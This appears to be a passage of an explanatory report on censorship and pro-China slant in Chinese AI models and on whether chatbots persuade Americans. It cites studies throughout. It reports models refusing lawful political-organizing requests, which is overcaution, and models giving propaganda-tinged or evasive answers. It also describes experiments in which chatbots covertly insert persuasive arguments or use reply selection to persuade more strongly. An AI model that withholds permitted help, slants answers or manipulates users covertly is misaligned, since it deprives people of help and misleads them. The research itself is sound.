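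According to Albergotti, the American research group China Media Project called DeepSeek a "much more sophisticated propaganda tool than we all ...", one aimed at offering "guidance" that serves China's strategic interests. An Estonian report described by the fact-checking site StopFake gives an example of this subtler slant. When asked about atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, DeepSeek vaguely acknowledged international concern and then added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". A search for refusals or false statements could easily miss an answer like that.

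### Why do the tests disagree?

The choice of questions makes the biggest difference. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, wanted to find slant that users wouldn't expect. They took 1,200 news stories from a Taiwanese database, covering everything from geopolitics to sports, and turned them into general questions with no names, dates or places. A story about layoffs at one factory, for example, might become a question about the effects of corporate layoffs. They put the questions to R1 and to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and the table gives the number of answers out of 1,200 that contained Chinese propaganda:

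| Language of the question | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 2 |
| Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan | 29 | 19 |
| Simplified Chinese, used in mainland China | 82 | 58 |

R1 produced about 1.5 times as many such answers as OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Chinese, but neither model produced enough in English to compare. R1 also gave 60 answers hostile to the United States in Simplified Chinese and 5 in English, while o3-mini-high gave none in any language.

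Naseh and colleagues instead wrote 30 questions on each of 96 subjects that Chinese censors are sensitive about. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% of the questions on another 20. Its English answers almost always contain propaganda when the question is about Tiananmen Square, but almost never when it is about layoffs. How often American users see propaganda depends on how often they ask each kind of question, which neither study measured.

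The *R1dacted* study also produced a collection of 10,030 English prompts. Naseh and colleagues removed any prompt that one of three American models flagged as harmful, then kept only those that R1 censored. The collection shows that R1 censors a wide range of topics, but it can't be used to measure how often R1 censors because it leaves out the prompts that R1 answered without censorship.

Some tests confuse political censorship with ordinary safety rules. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in January 2025 the security firm Promptfoo asked DeepSeek 1,156 questions and concluded that it followed Communist Party restrictions. Naseh and colleagues later examined a public set of 1,156 prompts, apparently the same one, and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts were requests that any cautious model would refuse.

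A good way to separate censorship from general caution about violence or state abuses is to pair each question about China with a similar one about somewhere else. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) pairs Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings of students at Kent State University in Ohio, and Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. In 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not its counterpart, which general caution can't explain.

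American government tests show that language is the next largest source of disagreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. The evaluation used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

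The percentages behind that ratio are less alarming. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate in English was only about twice the American rate.

A few months later, CAISI found an even larger difference between languages in Kimi K2 Thinking. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these scores can't be compared with the September ones. The Chinese-language results matter more for people in the United States who write to a model in Chinese, such as immigrants and students from China, than for most Americans.

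Researchers also access the models in different ways. Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's API, so their results include the 12 topics that DeepSeek's servers blocked or left blank. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and it notes that tests through an API might give different results.

Finally, the studies differ in which answers they count as slanted. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate only if it lacked the key facts, so one that got the facts right but praised the government throughout would not count. Huang and colleagues set a much lower threshold. They asked GPT-4o to score each answer on five signs of propaganda, and even a weak trace of one was enough for the answer to count. GPT-4o comes from OpenAI, which also made one of the two models in the comparison. A human annotator who checked a sample mostly agreed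 with GPT-4o's labels, but this was only one person's judgment, and reasonable people differ on what counts as propaganda.

### How slanted are the models of 2026?

Most of the models in these tests are now old. Newer results suggest that some Chinese models are still censored and at least one is almost uncensored, though only for certain kinds of request.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. Each had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, differing only in the names of the cities and the government. The researchers gave the requests in English to four Chinese models: Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max, ByteDance's Doubao and a DeepSeek model. Together, the models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of those set in foreign cities such as Atlanta. In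 one case, Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in China and pointed the user to official channels.

Chinese models refused 24% of the requests set outside China, so an American who wants to organize a petition in Atlanta would usually get help from one. But American models refused none of these requests, so the refusal rate is a drawback even for someone with no interest in China.

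The pattern of refusals resembles Chinese censorship of social media, which earlier research found to be harsher on attempts to organize people than on criticism. The four Chinese models refused 60% of requests to mobilize people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to mobilize people in support of a government. But they were less selective than the censors, and refused 42% of requests that only criticized a government. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers have reason to block too much because they risk punishment for letting complaints through and, unlike the state, don't benefit from learning about the government's failures.

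When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models refused outright less often. But 23% of their answers avoided the request in other ways, such as recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would have made the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were.

Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, tested several of the models that became popular in the summer of 2026. They asked models to write social media posts in English based on 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and on 50 well-supported claims critical of China, such as the army's violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. The table gives the percentage of requests for which a model wrote a post that kept the claim intact:

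| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Google Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 90% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GLM-5.2 behaved much like Google's model, while Kimi K3 and both DeepSeek models usually failed to write the critical posts. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests that Quelle and colleagues sent to Kimi. If Kimi had written posts for all 55, its success rate on critical requests would have risen from 24% to about 52%, still far below its 88% rate for uncontroversial facts. The API's filter explains only part of the gap, so a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 could still often fail to write posts criticizing China, even without that filter.

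GLM-5.2 is willing to criticize China, but this doesn't show good judgment in general, because the model seems to write almost anything a user asks for. It wrote posts that preserved or strengthened 76% of the claims Quelle and colleagues had taken from Russian, Chinese and Iranian information operations. Writing a post is also different from answering a question, so GLM-5.2 could still give slanted answers about Taiwan. CAISI's assessment of the model covers its abilities and safeguards but includes no test of political content.

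Messing, a co-author of Waight and colleagues' paper, compared nine current models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were the most favorable to China in both English and Chinese. Some of its English answers used official slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy". Slant of this kind would reach American readers without a refusal to alert them to it. However, Messing found the slogans through spot checks and doesn't report how common they were.

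### Are American models free of Beijing's influence?

American models showed less pro-China slant than Chinese ones in most of these tests, but they still showed some. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, 58 of o3-mini-high's answers in Simplified Chinese contained propaganda, about 70% as many as R1's. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23% of requests set in China and none of those set abroad. They may have refused because organizing a petition in China could endanger the user, but the experiment can't show whether that is why. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote posts about claims critical of China less often than about uncontroversial facts, whereas Claude Opus 5 did the opposite.

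American developers don't have to follow Chinese content rules, but their models are trained on some of the same text as Chinese models. Waight and colleagues took 20-word phrases distinctive of Chinese state media and gave commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese internet. This strongly suggests that their training data included state media. In a separate experiment, GPT-3.5 gave answers more favorable to China when the question was in Chinese than in English.

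The problem persists in newer American models. Messing repeated the tests and found that current models reproduced the phrases much more often than the older ones, probably because larger models memorize more. Every current model Messing tested, including the American ones, was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

These results help explain why two studies seem to disagree about whether language or the choice of model matters more. Huang and colleagues found that switching R1 from Simplified Chinese to English cut its propaganda count from 82 to 1, while switching to OpenAI's model in Chinese cut it only to 58. Pan and Xu found that refusals differed more between Chinese and American models than between languages. Mild slant on everyday subjects probably comes mostly from the training text, which differs by language, while refusals on sensitive subjects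 probably come mostly from the developer's later training and filters. If so, an American company could avoid most refusals about Tiananmen by choosing an American model, but would have more trouble avoiding mild slant in a product for Chinese speakers.

It also isn't obvious what a neutral model would look like. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 politically important people and measured how favorable the descriptions were. The results differed between regions and languages, but American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at users abroad differed from those aimed at users at home. American models are a useful standard for questions about Tiananmen, where the basic facts are clear, but a weaker one for questions whose answers depend on political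 values.

### What happens when an American company modifies a Chinese model?

Slant can disappear in a derivative model, depending on how a company makes it. In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to Albergotti, the DeepSeek model refused sensitive questions or gave answers that flattered China, but the new model did neither. When asked about the Uyghur camps, it said the evidence showed the Chinese state had held people in "internment-type facilities".

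CTGT tested the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged the answers, so the result depends less on one company's idea of slant. But CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship didn't carry over.

The most likely reason is that a new model learns mainly what its training examples demonstrate. CTGT designed its model for financial reasoning, and examples of how to price stock options teach a model very little about how to answer questions on Xinjiang. The six small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 also support this explanation, since they censored no more than 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. But the experiment in which 30 examples about Taiwan produced near-total censorship shows that distillation can pass on slant with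 very few examples if they contain it. A company that distills a Chinese model to build a history tutor should therefore expect more slant than one that distills it for accounting.

A company that retrains the Chinese weights themselves starts with whatever slant they contain. Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove that slant from R1. It identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and used these to train a version called R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues tested this version on all 10,030 of their prompts and found no censored answers. They report that it also kept R1's scores on reasoning tests.

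Removing censorship did not make the answers accurate, so a company could replace refusals with confident mistakes without realizing it. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer the questions it had censored, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether its answers or R1-1776's were more factual. GPT-4.1 preferred the original R1 in 58% of cases. In one example, it faulted R1-1776 for wrongly calling the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader in the 1989 protests.

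Most American companies that modify Chinese models have other goals. Anysphere trained Kimi further for programming, Harvey trained it further for legal work, and Airbnb customized Qwen for customer support. Neither CTGT's distilled model nor Perplexity's deliberate retraining is a close guide to what happens in these cases. Training on code might not change Kimi's answers about Taiwan, but programmers would have little reason to ask it about Taiwan.

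Slant could matter more in work that touches on China without being openly political. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, told Albergotti that financial firms worry about how such a model would describe risk in the Chinese property sector. Before using the model, a bank could test it by asking for reports on property companies in China and elsewhere with the same debts and sales, then comparing the warnings.

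## Could a Chinese model win the marketplace of ideas?

Slanted answers matter politically only if they change what people believe. Chatbots may not meet the conditions assumed in the marketplace of ideas, an old theory about what happens when ideas compete openly. That theory underlies the common view that a free country has little to fear from slanted answers, because Beijing can make its case and Americans can reject it.

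### Mill, Holmes and the *Peking Review*

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for open discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). A silenced opinion may be true, and whoever silences it assumes they can't be wrong. A mostly false opinion may still contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is entirely right, people who never hear it challenged forget the reasons for it and hold it as a prejudice. Mill did not think truth wins automatically, and he called the belief that it always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" people repeat. He also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, not just from their teachers.

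Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared competition between ideas to a market in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). The Supreme Court had upheld the convictions of Jacob Abrams and several other Russian immigrants, who in 1918 distributed leaflets in New York that denounced American military intervention in Russia and called for a general strike. Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is the power of a thought "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He made an exception for speech that threatens immediate harm, and he called the arrangement an experiment.

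In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected readers as well as speakers. A 1962 law required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" that arrived from abroad in unsealed mail until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Post Office held a copy of the Chinese magazine *Peking Review* addressed to Corliss Lamont, an American writer and publisher of pamphlets. The Court struck down the requirement without dissent, because people might be afraid to ask the government for such material. Justice William Brennan added that it would be "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers".

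Critics have attacked the market theory for decades. The legal scholar Stanley Ingber argued in 1984 that the market favors ideas that already have powerful supporters, and that audiences are less rational than the theory requires. In 1996 the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox argued that a competitive market tends to give customers what they want, which may not be the truth. Their argument applies directly to chatbots.

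### Why a chatbot may be a poor market

Anyone who picked up one of Abrams's leaflets could show it to a neighbor, and a newspaper could print a reply. Justice Louis Brandeis, who had joined Holmes's dissent, wrote in 1927 that when there is time for discussion, the remedy for harmful speech is "more speech, not enforced silence". But a chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen with no rival answer beside it, and other people can't reply because they haven't seen it.

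Users also can't weigh an idea that an answer leaves out, as when an answer about the Chinese internet doesn't mention the Great Firewall. Lamont knew where the *Peking Review* came from and could read it with that in mind. Some users of a Chinese model don't know that it is Chinese, as happened with Cursor's Composer 2.

Holmes's test also assumes that people accept or reject ideas on their merits, but people mostly choose AI models for price and performance. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* quotes a Reddit user who considered China's internal matters none of their business and wrote, "I would just like some computer plz". A cheap model could therefore spread political views even if its users never weighed them against others. For the same reason, a Chinese model's popularity isn't evidence that Americans agree with its politics.

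Even attentive users may be poor judges of what a chatbot tells them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), nearly 7,000 people talked with human or AI persuaders. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relation). False claims also persuaded people about as well as true ones. These findings are a problem for Holmes's test whichever country a model comes from.

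Defenders of the theory can answer some of this by pointing out that Americans who use a Chinese model also have search engines, newspapers, friends and other chatbots, and can switch in a minute. Researchers can also check what a model tells people by asking it the same questions and publishing the answers. Open weights make such checks easier, since a developer can't alter a copy that someone else has downloaded. This reply is convincing for famous subjects such as Tiananmen but weaker for obscure ones, because people seldom check an answer they have no reason to doubt. American chatbots don't meet Mill's stricter standard either, since they too summarize views that nobody in the conversation holds.

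Some researchers and politicians fear that Chinese models will change American minds. Siyi Zhou, who helped test DeepSeek R1 on topics that Chinese authorities had suppressed, told ChinaFile that an answer "might be pure propaganda" and worries that people treat such answers as authoritative. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago called it "short-sighted" to dismiss the censorship, because misinformation could spread to nonpolitical subjects. The House Select Committee on China has accused DeepSeek of spreading Beijing's propaganda.

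### From use to belief

For the fear to come true, people have to use a Chinese model, ask it about a subject on which Beijing has a position, get a slanted answer, change their minds because of it, and keep their new views. Some people drop out at each step. A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows how many might be left.

Suppose a million Americans use a Chinese model over a year, in its own app or an unmodified copy, and have 200 conversations each. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million publicly available chatbot conversations and found political content in 2.3% of those from North America. At that rate, each person would average 4.6 political conversations a year. If one in twenty of those is about a subject such as Taiwan or Xinjiang, users average 0.23 such conversations each, and perhaps 20% of them have at least one. Suppose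 half of these people get a slanted answer, a rate well above some test results in English and well below others.

An eight-week experiment gives some idea of how many people would change sides. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot slip arguments about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, into people's everyday conversations. Support for a specific proposal moved by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. Only about half of the people received an argument, so the effect on those who did was perhaps two points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 15% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained five to ten months later.

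The last two columns of the table raise one number at a time and leave the others alone:

| Step | Assumption | People left | Higher assumption | Final number if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a Chinese model | 1 million | 1,000,000 | 5 million | 1,500 |
| Ask about a sensitive subject | 20% | 200,000 | 40% | 600 |
| Get a slanted answer | 50% | 100,000 | 100% | 600 |
| Change sides | 2% | 2,000 | 21% | 3,150 |
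| Stay changed for months | 15% | 300 | 40% | 800 |

With the starting numbers, 300 of the million users end up with a lasting change of opinion. Doubling any one number doubles the result, so the most important number is the one where the guess could be furthest wrong, which is the chance of changing sides. That chance could be close to zero if the model only gives slanted answers, but a single openly persuasive conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment moved people by 21 points. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether a Chinese model argues for Beijing's position or only slants its answers.

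The calculation may overstate the effect for two reasons. First, some people who ask DeepSeek about Tiananmen already know the answer and just want to watch it refuse. A user of DeepSeek's Reddit forum complained about people who asked the same political questions over and over. Second, American models also give some slanted answers, so the calculation should count only the difference in slant between Chinese and American models.

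However, counting people who change sides leaves out those who had no side to begin with. If someone who has never heard of the camps in Xinjiang asks about the region and gets an answer that doesn't mention the camps, their opinion may not change, but the harm is that they still don't know the camps exist. Most experiments on chatbot persuasion measure opinions, so they could miss this harm too.

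### Do Americans discount a Chinese chatbot?

Americans might discount what a Chinese model tells them. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested this in April 2026 with 403 American adults. Half read that they would talk to DiscoveryAI, a new American model, and half that they would talk to ZhengheAI, a new Chinese one. Each person then debated the chatbot for three rounds on either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against the person's starting view.

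On average, people moved about 10 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Labeling the chatbot as Chinese made no detectable difference to how far they moved. People who expected a Chinese model trusted its intentions somewhat less before the debate, but they rated its competence just as highly.

Both groups were actually talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label, not whether a Chinese model's content persuades people. Neither topic was about China. An American might accept a Chinese chatbot's argument about social media but still be suspicious of one about Taiwan. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect, and the evidence for no difference was weaker on surveillance than on social media.

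An explicit warning of bias does reduce persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

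The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23% and the stronger one by 28%. Without a warning, 34% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who read the stronger warning. People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more often.

The results of the two experiments are fairly compatible. With a Chinese label, people learn where a model comes from but have to work out what that means for the argument they are reading. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that the model was biased against their own side. But those warnings concerned American parties, and a warning about Beijing may not provoke the same loyalty. The warnings also made people resist arguments that most economists consider correct, so a warning on every Chinese model could make users doubt accurate answers as well as slanted ones.

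### What kind of content persuades people?

Chatbots can be very persuasive when told to be. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven American models on 19,145 people. On average, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5.

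*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how chatbots change political opinions. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models, including several of Alibaba's older Qwen models. Telling a model only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

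The same researchers trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of the far larger GPT-4o. Anyone with the right data could do the same to a downloaded Chinese model, whether or not they share Beijing's aims.

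In the 2026 experiments, AI persuaders made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced an AI to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 and lost its advantage over champion debaters. If the number of claims matters that much, the censorship in Chinese models is mostly a poor way to persuade. A refusal contains no claims, and a stock sentence about Taiwan contains one or two. A long, detailed answer that selects its facts carefully would be more persuasive.

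An experiment with videos suggests that the tone of pro-China content matters too. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds included real videos by pro-China influencers, some included Chinese state media, and others had only unrelated entertainment.

The influencers' videos made viewers more favorable toward China and improved their opinion of its economy, culture and political system. State media made viewers angrier and less favorable toward China. Each extra minute of influencer videos raised favorability by 0.1 on a four-point scale, while each extra minute of state media lowered it by 0.05. The videos that most improved China's image were generally about modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure, while those that most damaged it criticized the United States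 or displayed Chinese power.

Neither kind of video changed how many people signed a petition condemning the Tiananmen massacre, and the researchers did not measure how long the changes in attitude lasted. Unlike chatbots, short videos also reach people who haven't asked about China. Still, official slogans in a chatbot's answers might put Americans off, as state media did. Cheerful answers about Chinese trains and electric cars could do more for Beijing's image without containing anything false.

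### What if nobody tells the model to persuade?

Most of the large effects come from models instructed to argue for one side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with the same models behaving normally. The researchers first measured each model's political leanings, then ran an experiment with 1,523 Americans on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. They randomly assigned people to discuss each topic for three minutes with a model instructed to argue a side, to discuss it with a model given no such instructions, or to talk to no model.

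In one experiment, models told to argue a side shifted opinion by more than 10 percentage points compared with models given no such instruction. Models without the instruction did not detectably shift opinion toward their own leanings. One of the conservative-leaning models used on immigration was Chinese, Z.ai's GLM 5 Turbo, but the experiment did not test it on a Chinese subject.

This is the best reason to doubt that mild slant changes many minds. But Americans already have firm opinions about guns and taxes, while many know little about Xinjiang, and a slanted answer may have more effect on someone with no prior view. Three minutes is also a short time, and a model's slant on immigration may be less apparent in conversation than a Chinese model's position on Taiwan.

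An ordinary conversation with a model can still change opinions. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models, including DeepSeek V3.1, or talked about travel instead. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The shifts were similar in size across the models, including DeepSeek.

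The researchers compared these shifts with those in deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both. That may explain why Hewitt and colleagues found changes in opinion while Aldahoul and colleagues found no movement toward a model's own leanings, since people can learn from a conversation without adopting the model's politics. None of the proposals concerned China's government, however, so DeepSeek had little opportunity to repeat Beijing's positions.

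### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A developer that wanted to influence Americans could tell its model to bring up a subject before users ask. Velez and colleagues tested this with 3,160 voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 for four weeks, long enough to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. A second group used the normal chatbot, and a third did the same but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

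The researchers measured the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. A separate test of open persuasion on the same subject showed that the models could move opinion further, by 0.56 for DeepSeek and 0.82 for Claude.

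Part of the problem was that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and four in ten people in that group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added a news story and suggested conversation topics about the economy to create more openings. But people whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few, and their opinions moved no further. The hidden arguments were also short, typically 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

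Users who received the hidden arguments still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A Chinese company that tried this would risk losing some American customers while gaining very little influence, at least on a subject that users rarely raise.

This result may not carry over to China. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild, and they did not train the models to persuade. A developer could build a slant into the weights, where it would affect every relevant answer without awkward changes of subject. A government might also care less than a company about losing customers. Even a shift too small to matter for most purposes could matter in a very close election.

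### How long do the effects last?

The effects of a persuasive conversation fade over weeks and months. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot promoted a positive view of social media, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% remained after a month. The longest follow-up, in the 2026 study, included 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

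A person who uses a chatbot regularly may hear the same argument again before the effect of hearing it the first time has worn off. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, 40% of the total effect survives from each month to the next, and the effects add up. The total would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ...), so repetition would maintain the change in opinion but not make it grow indefinitely. Even this estimate may be too high for brief hidden arguments, since the weekly surveys in Velez and colleagues' experiment showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

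### What nobody has measured

No study has yet measured how months of ordinary use of a Chinese model affect Americans when nobody has told the model to persuade them. Velez and colleagues ran the study that came closest to that duration, but they wrote the instruction to persuade themselves, chose an American policy issue, and let participants switch between DeepSeek and Claude. As a result, even their control group can't show what DeepSeek does on its own.

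Usage records can't easily fill the gap. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that chatbot companies own most of the data on real conversations, and that these records don't show whether the model caused a change in the user. If regular DeepSeek users liked China more than ChatGPT users do, they might have felt that way before they started using DeepSeek.

The effect may also be too small to detect without a very large experiment. Velez and colleagues had final answers from 2,566 people and could only just distinguish an effect of 0.034 standard deviations from chance. Detecting an effect half that size with the same confidence would require about four times as many people, or roughly 10,000. Researchers would also have to keep participants using the assigned model for months and asking it about China often enough for its slant to appear, without prompting them so much that they no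 longer used it as they ordinarily would.

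## How does a popular Chinese model become evidence that America is losing a race?

Whatever Chinese models do to their users' opinions, their popularity has already changed how Americans argue about AI policy. When a new one takes off, investors, politicians and journalists often treat it as a sign that the United States is losing a race with China. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. Many Americans use a Chinese model, so it must be nearly as good as the best American ones.
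2. The American lead is therefore small.
3. China may soon pass the United States.
4. The first country to reach some level of AI will gain a lasting advantage.
5. The United States must therefore move faster or hold China back.

Hardly anyone makes the whole argument at once. Most people state only a step or two, and some of the best-known statements reject other steps.

### From "Sputnik moment" to export controls

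On January 26, 2025, as DeepSeek's app climbed the charts, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, had convinced many Americans that their country had fallen behind. By making the comparison, Andreessen treated an impressive product as a sign that America's lead was under threat. But two days earlier, he had called R1 "a profound gift to the world" because anyone could download it.

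President Trump concluded that America must move faster. He told House Republicans on January 27 that DeepSeek's release should be "a wake-up call for our industries", which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI, since American companies could use the same methods.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, thought that many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated". He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3 was cheap to train, but it only came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, so its cost was roughly in line with that trend.

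Amodei was worried about future AI. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China couldn't get them, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI. Because AI can help to build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He therefore wanted stricter export controls on chips. This argument doesn't depend on whether Americans install DeepSeek's app. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* criticized it, describing the choice as one between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by the Chinese.

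Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) came closer to the full argument on July 17, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. It cited K3's high rankings on Arena's leaderboards and its price, 40% below that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It concluded that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone", and that the Trump administration had to decide whether safety rules would slow American labs while China sped up. The article did mention that K3 might have benefited from distillation and smuggled chips, and that American labs had stronger models on the way.

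### What does popularity show about ability?

Popularity is some evidence of ability. Airbnb wouldn't let a useless model handle 80,000 customer exchanges a day, however little it cost. But Airbnb's use of the model only shows that it is good enough for that job, and most jobs don't need the best model available. Augusto Marietti, the chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios that use of open models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive".

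DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that a model's popularity can be a poor measure of its ability. Lindy found a V4 model good enough to replace Claude. But when government testers at CAISI looked for an American model of similar price and performance to compare with V4 Pro, only GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's small models, qualified.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from school exams. If many students answer many questions, a statistical model can work out from the pattern of right and wrong answers how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students, and puts ability and difficulty on one scale:

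odds of solving a task = 10^((model's ability − task's difficulty) / 400)

V4 Pro scored 800 for ability, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. To express this gap in months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model that performed about as well as V4 Pro and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

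DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied a lag of only about two months. Much of the difference between that figure and CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97% against 100% on one contest. But it scored 44% against 78% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because a developer can't train for a test it has never seen, and CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results.

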